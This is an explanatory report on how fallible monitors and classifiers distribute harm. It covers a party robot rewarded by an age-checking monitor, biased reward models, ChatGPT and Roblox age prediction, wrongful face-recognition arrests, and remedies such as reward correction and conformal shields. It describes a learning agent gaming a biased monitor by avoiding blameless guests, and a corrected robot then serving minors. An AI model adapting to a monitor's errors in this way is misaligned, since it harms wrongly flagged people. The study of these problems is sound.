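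*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats comparing error rates among the people a system accepted as a naive way to check for unfairness. It studies the alternative of using a predictor to fill in the missing outcomes for everyone else, where the predictor's errors distort the measured fairness. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), standard corrections for biased samples often fail here too, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. Such corrections typically give more weight to underrepresented cases, which is impossible when there are none, as with deliveries to table B at the party.

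Even a complete record of flags wouldn't show whether a monitor is unfair to a table or the table has more minors. Table B's flag rate of 0.32 fits a monitor that falsely flags 25% of adults at a table with 10% minors equally as well as one that falsely flags 5% of adults at a table with 30% minors. Someone has to check guests' real ages to distinguish the two cases. If the reference data contain errors that differ between groups, this check can also mislead. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) constructs a case in which a classifier trained on such data seems fair but isn't.

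Some algorithms resolve the ambiguity by assumption. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang et al., 2019) studies a learner whose observed rewards are biased against one group. It assumes that the groups' true average rewards are equal, so the algorithm treats the average difference as bias and subtracts it. This would be correct if both tables had 10% minors, but it would discount real violations if table B had 30%.

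Having to learn the bias can also increase losses. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, prove that the worst-case loss over *T* decisions can grow roughly as *T*^(2/3), compared with about √*T* in similar problems without bias. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million decisions. In favorable cases, though, the bias makes learning no harder.

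### How avoidance preserves a mistake

The robot's estimate for table B is accurate, since deliveries there do bring flags 32% of the time, but avoidance can also preserve an estimate that was wrong from the start. Suppose instead that both tables have a flag rate of 14%, and that the robot decides whether to keep serving each table after five deliveries there. There is a 15% chance that two or more of the five deliveries to table B draw a flag, which puts the estimated rate at 40% or higher. If the robot then stops going there, it gets no new data to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low corrects itself, because the robot keeps serving the table and updating the estimate.

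In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) model hiring by firms without prejudice. The firms hire one after another, share their data, and predict each candidate's skill from past hires in the same group. The groups are equally skilled, but the firms have to learn how to interpret each group's credentials. If the early data happen to make firms undervalue the minority, they rarely hire from it, so no new data correct the estimate. The average loss per hire fades over time if the groups are equal in size, but its expected value doesn't fade if one group is larger.

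The model depends on firms that hire only once and so gain nothing by experimenting. A reinforcement learner does experiment during training, and might return to table B often enough to learn that it had just been unlucky there, but it usually experiments less or not at all once training ends. Experimenting wouldn't help if the monitor really did flag a third of deliveries there. If the classifier's developers retrain it on the servings it has judged, they face the same shortage of data, because they get new examples only from table A.

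A similar loop occurs in policing, driven by attention instead of avoidance. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler et al., 2017) models software that sends officers where they have found crime before. Officers find more crime where they patrol, so the software can keep sending them to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Residents' crime reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. At the party, complaints from thirsty adults at table B would be a similar outside source of information.

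### Statistical discrimination

Economists have long asked how decision-makers without prejudice could treat groups unequally. The theory of *statistical discrimination*, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, holds that employers who can't observe a worker's skill rely on group membership as evidence. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate Phelps's model of an employer who has only a fallible test:

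predicted skill = (1 − *γ*) × group average + *γ* × test score

Here *γ* is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real skill. The less reliable the test is for a group, the more the employer relies on the group's average. Suppose two groups average 100, and *γ* is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A score of 120 then predicts a skill of 116 in the first group and 108 in the second, while a score of 80 predicts 84 and 92.

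Aigner and Cain object that this isn't discrimination between groups, because the two groups' average pay is the same. Skilled workers in the second group lose and unskilled ones gain. They also criticize Phelps for assuming that Black workers had lower average ability, since economists define discrimination as unequal pay for equal ability.

Unequal reliability produces unequal outcomes once decisions depend on a cutoff, such as an employer's minimum predicted skill or the robot's *g* / *k*. If true skill has a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, and the employer hires only people whose predicted skill is at least 110, it hires about 23% of the first group and 15% of the second. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case, with a perfect test for one group and a useless one for the other, in which employers hire half of the first group and nobody from the second.

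They nevertheless doubt that these theories explain much of the discrimination in real labor markets, because employers who misjudge a group lose money to competitors who don't, and have a reason to develop better tests. A test that simply scored one group too low would do no harm in their model, because employers who knew about it would add the difference back.

Neither experience nor competition protects the guests at table B. An employer can learn from experience that a test is bad, because profit depends on what workers actually produce. But the robot's reward depends on the monitor's verdict, so serving these blameless adults really does lower its reward, and a competing robot under the same monitor would avoid them too.

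Unequal treatment can arise without unequal errors. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models two groups with the same abilities and training costs, and a test that is equally informative about both. Workers decide whether to train, and employers then give the better job to those who score well enough on the test. Suppose an employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one. If it believes that half of a group is qualified, it promotes anyone whose result is at least as likely to come from a qualified worker as from an unqualified one. If it believes that only a fifth is qualified, it requires a result at least four times as likely to come from a qualified worker. The higher standard can make training less worthwhile, so fewer members of that group train and the employer's belief becomes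 true.

The loop works only if people can change the trait the employer cares about. Guests can't change their age in response to the robot, but they might stop carrying identity cards if it never came to their table.

### Learning agents that choose by color

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest experiment with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained agents to pair up and row a boat across a river to collect apples. Good partners paddled, while bad ones flailed and slowed the boat. Each player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it during an episode. Each learner trained among 20 previously trained players, of whom half were purple and half were good partners. The researchers varied only how strongly color correlated with behavior. They then tested each learner with new players whose color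 had nothing to do with their behavior.

A discrimination index compared how much the learners' choices depended on color with how much they depended on behavior. Choosing at random gives a value between about −10 and 10, and choosing only by color gives 28 to 48.

| Agent | Races per episode | Index, first race | Index, last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
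| with memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| with memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

These averages include learners from unbiased communities. Learners from the most biased communities often chose almost entirely by color. Memory and longer episodes reduced the index, but no type of agent reliably ignored color, even with eight races, enough to try every partner.

Discrimination rose roughly in proportion to the link between color and behavior, which counts against the two-table calculation. The researchers' theory, like the calculation, had predicted a cutoff, with agents fully exploiting any detectable link. The researchers suggest that agents hedged because the mix of players in each episode was random. A trained robot might likewise shift gradually away from table B as the flag rate rose.

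The experiment also had no faulty monitor. Color did predict behavior during training, whereas the adults at table B do nothing wrong. The same learning should occur with a faulty monitor, but this is an inference from the fact that the agent receives only a number in either case.

### Biased classifiers and language models

Evidence on unequal false alarms comes mainly from attempts to stop language models from producing abusive text. Toxicity classifiers flag harmless text more often when it is in African American English or mentions a minority identity. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used data with this bias to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, away from toxic language. It measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. One method multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets by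 2.1 if they were in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 if they mentioned a minority identity. With another method, stronger steering magnified the classifier's bias, as a larger *k* does. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest steering.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect from filtering a model's training text with a commercial toxicity classifier. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged that most of the outputs the classifier still rated as probably toxic were harmless. The flag-rate formula predicts this, because when violations become rare, most of the remaining flags are false alarms. With one strict filter, 30.2% of the outputs that the classifier still flagged contained the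 word "gay".

The classifier's labels also showed a group difference that human raters didn't see. For that filtered model, the classifier labeled at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets similarly low average scores, 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both studies filtered or steered a model instead of penalizing it through reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The closest thing to a monitor in current practice is a *reward model*, which scores a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same material in two dialects. All 17 matched the preferred answers less often when the material was in African American Language,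 by an average of 4 percentage points.

Whether reward models penalize the dialect itself is less clear. All 17 scored the mainstream versions higher when software had produced the dialect text. On pairs written by people, however, nine scored the African American versions higher and six scored the mainstream versions higher. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports that reward models favored words specific to the dialect in isolation but penalized full answers written in it, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. Neither study trained a language model on these rewards to see what it would learn.

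### Cars and robots

Pedestrian detectors show how unequal perception can be in machines that move among people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight of them on street images with 19,524 labeled adults and 591 labeled children:

| Share of pedestrians missed | Adults | Children | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all images | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% |
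| night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 33.2% | 36.6% |

Detectors miss children more often, perhaps partly because children take up less of the picture. The average difference in miss rate by skin tone was under half a percentage point, and three detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. Earlier audits had found the reverse. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites higher miss rates for darker skin, and *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports that the person detectors in social robots miss children, women and darker-skinned people more often.

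Suppose a monitor with these average miss rates penalized a learning car for passing too close to people. If the car could tell children from adults, any penalty between about 1.3 and 1.8 times the gain from not slowing down would teach it to keep its distance only from adults, because the monitor misses children more often. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since a car sees each person in many frames. The study tested detectors on still images and didn't train or test a driving policy.

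Work on robots has mostly raised the problem without measuring it. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) points out that a robot can't apply rules of fair treatment to people it fails to recognize. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns that humanoid robots may attend less to some people or misinterpret them more often. In *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (2023), a separately trained detector looks for biased behavior and corrects the robot during training. This detector is also a monitor, so the robot would adapt to its errors too.

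The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes research on the subject as nascent. None of the experiments above trained an agent on penalties from a face classifier with known error rates for each group and then counted how many people the agent served in each group. The jump from 20 points to 100 is therefore a prediction from the reward comparison, and the boat races suggest that a real agent might fall short of it.

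## Who has borne the harm where such classifiers are in use?

Software that classifies people by age or identity already affects what a chatbot will discuss with them, whom they may talk to in a game, and whether the police come to their door. These deployments provide evidence about who is harmed when the software errs, but not about whether an agent learned to adapt to the errors.

### The assistant that estimates its user's age

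The closest deployed parallel to the party monitor is age prediction in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to roll out on January 20, 2026. A classifier estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and the estimate determines which rules the assistant follows with that user. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and usage patterns over time. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general conversation topics. OpenAI describes the classifier as a switch for safeguards, not a source of rewards, so the parallel extends to the labels and rules but not to learning from rewards.

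When the age-prediction system is unsure of a user's age, it treats the user as a minor. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced this default four months before the rollout and conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. Like Challenge 25 in shops, the default wrongly flags more adults as possible minors so that fewer minors are missed.

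A user presumed to be a minor keeps their account but gets a more restricted assistant, called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. OpenAI designed it to limit graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It shows no ads. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

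Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have a fast and simple way to appeal. By November, according to its help page, verification wasn't available to every account, although adults moved to the teen version by an updated prediction could still verify at any time. Like any face-based estimate, the selfie check can also underestimate the age of adults who look young, and they may then need to show a document.

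### Twelve percent of minors

OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rate. The most often quoted figure comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% from internal tests and interprets it as the share of all users whom the system could misclassify. These may be different measurements or versions of the same one. The Journal's figure puts *m* at about 0.12, but neither report gives *f*, the share of adults classed as minors, so nobody outside the company can calculate *J*.

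The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* cites the 12% error rate alongside a figure of 100 million underage users a week, which would mean 12 million minors classed as adults. The real number is probably lower, because minors who give their true age at sign-up go straight to the teen version.

The missing false-alarm rate matters at least as much, since most users are adults. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users and 100 million of them are minors, each percentage point of *f* puts nine million adults in the teen version. At *f* = 0.1, the system would correctly restrict 88 million minors and wrongly restrict 90 million adults.

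Public evidence about those adults consists mostly of complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom saw the appeal process as an invasion of privacy. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that a similar system, which YouTube introduced in 2025, wrongly flagged many adults' accounts.

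There is more systematic evidence about minors whom the classifiers miss. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, had testers pose as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers eventually wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT's replies took that age into account, but the accounts kept their adult settings.

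This test can't be used to estimate a miss rate because it covered few accounts for only a week, the users were adults playing a part, and the classifier relies partly on long-term patterns. It does show that one part of a system can register a user's age while the part that selects the rules doesn't act on it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found the same gap in AI chatbots, which could estimate age but took no action when they identified a child, contrary to their providers' policies.

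A correct age label doesn't guarantee protection either. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, Common Sense Media ran 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT provided a resource in 77% of cases before the teen version launched and 74% afterward. The underlying model may also have changed between the two tests, so the teen version didn't necessarily cause the decline.

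### When both directions are dangerous

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has required a face-based age check for chat worldwide since January 2026. The check sorts players into age bands and limits whom each band can talk to. In a reply to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, Roblox cited a laboratory test in which the software's mean absolute error was 1.4 years for people under 18.

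Under the bell-curve calculation for age estimators, if errors center on the true age, a child on his 12th birthday would have about a 28% chance of being estimated at 13 or older, which would put him in an older band. A girl on her 14th birthday would have about a 13% chance of being estimated at 16 or older. Players in the 16–17 band can chat with people aged 13 to 24, so that mistake would let adult strangers talk to her.

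When age checks control access to alcohol, the dangerous mistake is judging a minor too old. Roblox also has to avoid judging an adult too young, because an adult placed in the 13–15 band can chat with children as young as nine. A higher age threshold protects minors at a party, but on Roblox it would put more adults among children, because doubtful cases would be treated as younger. The error may also harm someone whose age the software estimated correctly, such as a nine-year-old.

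Within a week of its global launch, Roblox's age check was misjudging users' ages. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* cites a *Wired* report that the check had classed children as adults and adults as children, and describes a boy who fooled it by drawing stubble and a mustache on his face. Mediaweek's *Roblox expands age checks amid child safety pressure* reports parents' complaints that the check had put children in less restricted versions of the service.

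Roblox admits that mistakes happen. Adults can redo the face check once or show an identity document, and parents can correct a child's age once. The company also looks for behavior that doesn't fit the estimated age and may then ask for another check. According to S&P Global, more than half of Roblox's 144 million daily users had completed the age check by April 2026. Users who decline can't chat at all, and KQED quotes one player who called the result Roblox's "silent era". The rule therefore harms even people whom the software would have judged correctly.

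When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tested Roblox in 2026, it found that adult strangers could still send children connection requests and view their profiles, according to Ars Technica's *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids* (2026). A more accurate age classifier wouldn't have prevented this, because these features didn't restrict contact by age.

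### Australia's age limit for social media

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The requirement doesn't cover Roblox. eSafety (2026) reported in March that fewer children under 16 had accounts than before, but that a substantial number had kept theirs or could open new ones.

Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety* reports that most children who still had accounts had not been asked to verify their age. Misjudged faces were therefore not the main reason these children still had accounts. A system's overall miss rate includes everyone it never checks, however accurate its software is.

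Some platforms also let children repeat the same check until it estimated their age at 16 or over. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of passing a 15-year-old, five attempts would give a 67% chance of passing at least once. Errors on the same face tend to recur, so the real increase would be smaller, but a child can change the lighting or put on glasses between attempts. The children adapted to the check's errors, and the platforms could have prevented this by limiting attempts.

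The eSafety report also contains early signs of benefit. Account ownership fell, and some educators told the regulator that students seemed relieved to be off social media. The educators' impressions don't measure how much harm the rule prevented.

### Arrests after a false match

When face recognition mistakes one person for another, the harm can be far greater than a restricted account. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, after software matched his driver's license photograph to a poor image of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours.

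*The Washington Post*'s *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight Americans, seven of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The real number may be much higher, because police often don't disclose that a search led them to a suspect. Eight people are too few to estimate how the risk differs between groups. Still, the pattern fits the laboratory evidence that much of the software produces false matches more often for Black faces.

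*The New York Times* reported another case in August 2025, and *The Guardian* reported two more in early 2026:

| Person arrested | Arrest | Time in custody | What contradicted the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevis Williams, a Black man | New York, April 2025 | more than two days | he was about eight inches taller than the suspect, and phone data put him miles away |
| Angela Lipps, a white woman | Tennessee, July 2025, for bank fraud in North Dakota | more than five months | bank records put her in Tennessee at the time |
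| Alvi Choudhury, a British man of South Asian descent | Southampton, January 2026, for a burglary about 100 miles away | almost ten hours | he looked visibly different from the man on the video |

Prosecutors dropped the charges against Williams and Lipps, and the British police released Choudhury without charge. While in jail, Lipps lost her home and her car.

In each case, a person decided to make the arrest, and police forces generally describe a match as only a lead. But the next piece of evidence may repeat the software's mistake. Detroit police showed Robert Williams's picture in a photo lineup to a security contractor, who picked him. The contractor hadn't witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. A search of a large gallery is designed to find the faces most like the suspect's, so a witness who sees one of them in a lineup is likely to be misled by the same resemblance.

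### Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the most detailed public record of a monitor that misidentified people. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. It collected tens of thousands of pictures of them, many from security cameras or employees' phones. When the system matched a customer's face to one of these pictures, it alerted employees, often with an instruction such as to ask the person to leave.

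The commission alleged thousands of false matches. Over five days, one picture in the gallery produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, more stores than one person was likely to have visited in that time. Employees followed customers around the store, searched them, called the police, or accused them of theft in front of friends and family. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told the company she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught.

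False matches were more likely in Rite Aid stores in mainly Black or Asian neighborhoods than in mainly white ones. The choice of stores added to the difference, because about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores with face recognition were. Even software with equal error rates would therefore have led stores to stop a disproportionate number of people who weren't white.

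According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, enforce its own standards for picture quality, or track how often alerts were wrong. One supplier's contract disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy. Rite Aid rejected the allegations and described the program as a pilot it had ended years earlier. It still accepted a settlement that banned it for five years from using face recognition for security and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. The settlement included no fine and no compensation for customers.

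### Four kinds of cost

The costs in these cases fall on four kinds of people and organizations:

| Who bears the cost | Age classifiers | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| the person the software misjudges | loses features, content or contact with friends | faces a search, an arrest or months in jail |
| the person a missed violation fails to protect | a child treated as an adult, or one whom a misplaced adult can reach | future victims of an offender who remains free |
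| the person who appeals | supplies a selfie or an identity document | has to find an alibi and often pay a lawyer |
| the operator | pays for checks, audits and settlements, or gives up a product | pays settlements, or loses the right to use the software |

Operators notice false alarms much more easily than missed violations. ChatGPT notifies users when an updated prediction moves them to the teen version, and adults moved by mistake have a reason to complain. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets no such notice and may prefer the adult version. An operator that judges its classifier by complaints will therefore learn mainly about false alarms, and if it loosens the threshold in response, more minors will pass as adults unnoticed.

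An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor has to reveal more to correct the error than an adult it judges correctly. In 2025, OpenAI called possible identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Discord, a chat platform, disclosed in October 2025 that attackers had breached an outside supplier and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had used such photographs to review appeals about age, and most of those users had supplied a document only to prove their age.

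### Who is legally answerable

Regulators have mostly pursued the company that used the classifier, even when another company supplied the software. The Federal Trade Commission acted against Rite Aid, not its suppliers. Australia's age limit applies to platforms and does not penalize children or parents. eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches of Australia's separate online safety codes and standards, some of which apply to Roblox, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia*.

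Roblox shows that many authorities can pursue the same operator. It made nine safety commitments to eSafety in September 2025, as Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions* recounts, and the regulator later tested whether it had kept them. In August 2026, Roblox signed a court-enforceable undertaking. According to eSafety, the company had three months to make the required changes, which include hiring an independent auditor to assess its age estimation. If Roblox breaches the undertaking, the regulator can go to court. In the United States, Roblox agreed in May to pay Nevada $12 million and to require both a face check and a government document, where previously either was enough, as Engadget's *Roblox vows to make changes* reports. The state's remedy for the operator's failures thus places a further burden on users. KQED reports more than 80 lawsuits over alleged child abuse and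 grooming on the platform.

The law is less settled in Britain. Roblox told Ofcom that neither the Online Safety Act nor Ofcom's code for protecting children specifically requires it to use "highly effective age assurance", the regulator's term for reliable age checks. It says the law requires measures proportionate to the risk and lets services choose alternatives, and that it introduced its checks voluntarily. If its reading of the law is right, Roblox could be answerable for failing to protect children adequately but not for the accuracy of its age estimates as such.

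It is also unsettled whether OpenAI is answerable when its classifier takes a child for an adult. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that by October 2026 the company faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm and suicide. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, nine months before age prediction began. His family's case is about what ChatGPT told him, so it can't settle the question of classifier errors.

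People wrongly arrested in the United States usually have to sue the city or the officers for compensation, and the outcome depends on more than the software's mistake. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone or on a lineup that follows directly from one. Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant, lost her lawsuit in 2025. The robbery victim had picked her picture from a lineup after a false match, and the judge found that the detective had enough evidence to seek a warrant. The victim's mistake, which resulted from the software's, therefore helped protect the police from liability.

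### An imperfect check or none

Operators' main defense is that an imperfect check still protects more children than none. Mediaweek reports that Roblox calls its system safer than relying on the birthdays users enter, which any child can change. Roblox also told Ofcom that face checks are one of several protections, including moderation and limits on sharing images. On a service that had trusted everyone's stated age, even a classifier with a 12% miss rate would catch 88% of the minors who had lied, provided that rate held for them.

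That calculation assumes the service stays the same. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an "adult mode" that would offer erotic conversations to users it believed to be adults. The feature would have given the 12% of minors whom the classifier missed official access to conversations that no minor could officially have before, so children could have been worse off with the check and adult mode than with neither. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web, drawing on a report in the *Financial Times*, attributes the decision to several problems besides the classifier, including illegal scenarios in the models' output, advisers' fears of emotional dependence, and investors' doubts about profit.

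Roblox has a stronger case, because players could chat before the check existed and the age bands stopped some of them from chatting with each other. But how much the check has reduced grooming is unknown. Roblox told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect.

A check can also make people less careful. Common Sense Media warns that parents who see ChatGPT respond to their child as a 13-year-old may assume that the teen protections are on. Fowler, whose institute at Common Sense Media ran the tests, wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the protections work. That would also require a reliable way to tell who is an adult, and would deprive teenagers of any benefits they get from the service.

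The defense is weakest for people who gain nothing from the check. A 20-year-old mistakenly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT suffers a small inconvenience from a rule that protects others, and can appeal. The girl whom Rite Aid's employees searched received no protection in return, and customers couldn't avoid the system because the company didn't tell them about it. Under US law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An operator can't meet that test just by showing that its monitor catches more violations than it would by chance.

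## Which remedies work, and whom do they burden?

An operator can reduce the harm from a fallible monitor's errors by correcting the rewards it produces, blocking actions when it is unsure, passing doubtful cases to a person, testing it more thoroughly, or no longer judging age from faces at all. Depending on the remedy, someone must supply known ages, wait for a decision, go without a drink or show a document.

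### Correcting the reward

A designer who knows a monitor's error rates can use the surrogate reward to restore the correct averages, but in practice someone has to estimate the rates first. El Mansouri and colleagues did this for reward models that score answers to school mathematics problems. They set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, changed numbers in half of the right answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward models' mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. Correcting for these rates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other pairings of a language model with a reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 percentage points. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

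These figures come from a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction cancels the constant part of the correction, leaving only a multiplication by 1/*J*, or about 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. A designer could get the same effect by weakening the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. The party robot has no group average to cancel the constant, so the correction would also stop false alarms from discouraging permitted work.

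El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all problems and leave finer rates to future work. At the party, a single pair leaves a bias. Take the two tables at which the monitor misses 5% of violations but falsely flags 5% of adults at table A and 25% at table B. With equal numbers of adults at each, the pooled rates are *f* = 0.15 and *m* = 0.05, and the corrected reward is:

−*k* × (*v* − 0.15) / 0.80

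Here *v* is 1 if the monitor flags the serving and 0 if it doesn't. A permitted serving should bring an average of 0 and a violation −*k*. The last three rows of the table assume, as before, that *g* = 1, *k* = 5, a tenth of the guests are minors, and the robot can't tell who they are:

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward for serving an adult, before multiplying by *k* | +0.125 | −0.125 |
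| Corrected reward for serving a minor, before multiplying by *k* | −1 | −1 |
| Gain per delivery, no correction | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| Gain per delivery, pooled correction | +1.06 | −0.06 |
| Gain per delivery, separate rates for each table | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The pooled correction gets the penalty for violations right, but the robot still avoids table B. The gap between the tables grows from 0.90 to about 1.13, because dividing by 0.80 magnifies every difference. Separate rates remove the gap, and the robot then serves everyone at both tables, including minors, because the correction doesn't help it tell minors from adults.

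Ignoring such differences can also hurt the group whose labels are correct. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* constructs a case in which one group's labels are all correct, while 70% of the other group's negative cases are labeled positive. A classifier required to find the same share of positives in both groups then finds only half of the first group's positives, though it could have found them all. The paper's remedy includes each group's error rates in both the training objective and the fairness constraint, which improved both accuracy and fairness in its experiments.

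Applying separate rates by sex or region of birth requires data on each guest's group, which must come from asking the guest or from another fallible classifier. El Mansouri and colleagues also give a formula for how many labelled cases are enough to estimate *J*. At table B, about 1,790 servings to known adults and as many to known minors are enough to estimate it to within 10% with 95% confidence. This is a cautious upper bound, but even a fraction of it would be hardest to collect for the smallest groups. A correct group average also doesn't help a woman whom the monitor misjudges every time. If she always sits in the same place, the robot still learns to avoid her.

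The correction also assumes that errors don't depend on the case. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang made half of the reference answers wrong in ways typical of the model, and gave one correction method the true error rates. Models trained with that method and four others still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than models trained on clean data. Repairing the data worked better. They found and fixed faulty annotations in 62% of 600 database questions, and models trained on the repaired set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher.

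Gupta and Joshi describe a partial exception, in which a verifier rejected right answers because of their format. A correction that kept its estimate up to date by sending about 10% of the rejections to a second verifier raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. No study in their survey had tested such corrections against errors that an agent can exploit. At the dim table, *J* is 0, so the correction is undefined.

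### Shields that allow for doubt

A shield can't rely on averages, because it has to allow or block each individual delivery. Most shields treat the classifier's best guess as fact. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guess with a *conformal prediction set*, a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. To build one for the party, a designer would collect pictures of people of known age and find the cutoff at which the sets contain the right label for, say, 95% of them. The set then contains one label if the picture is clear and both "adult" and "minor" if it is not. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every label in the set, so it blocks wine unless the set contains only "adult".

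Scarbro and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft on a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images, choosing among 15 combinations. When they raised the confidence level from 95% to 99.5%, the robot less often left the taxiway or turned too far, but it more often got stuck because the shield allowed no action. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than it did with an ordinary shield, but at higher levels it completed fewer.

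In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) also use the history of readings. They estimate from labelled data how often the classifier gives each reading in each true state, with a confidence interval around every rate. The shield keeps a range of probabilities for the true state, updates it after each reading, and allows an action only if that action is safe with a required probability throughout the range.

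One of their worked examples can be adapted to the party. Suppose the chance that a guest is an adult is between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier labels 70% to 90% of adults and 20% to 40% of minors as adults, and it labels this guest an adult. That raises the chance to between 0.54 and 0.87. If the shield requires at least 0.6, it still blocks the wine, because the low end of the range falls short. A second, independent "adult" reading would raise the range again.

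The table compares shields at the settings where each failed least, over 200 runs per setting. The last two rows use the camera data from the 2025 study:

| Test | Shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | one estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
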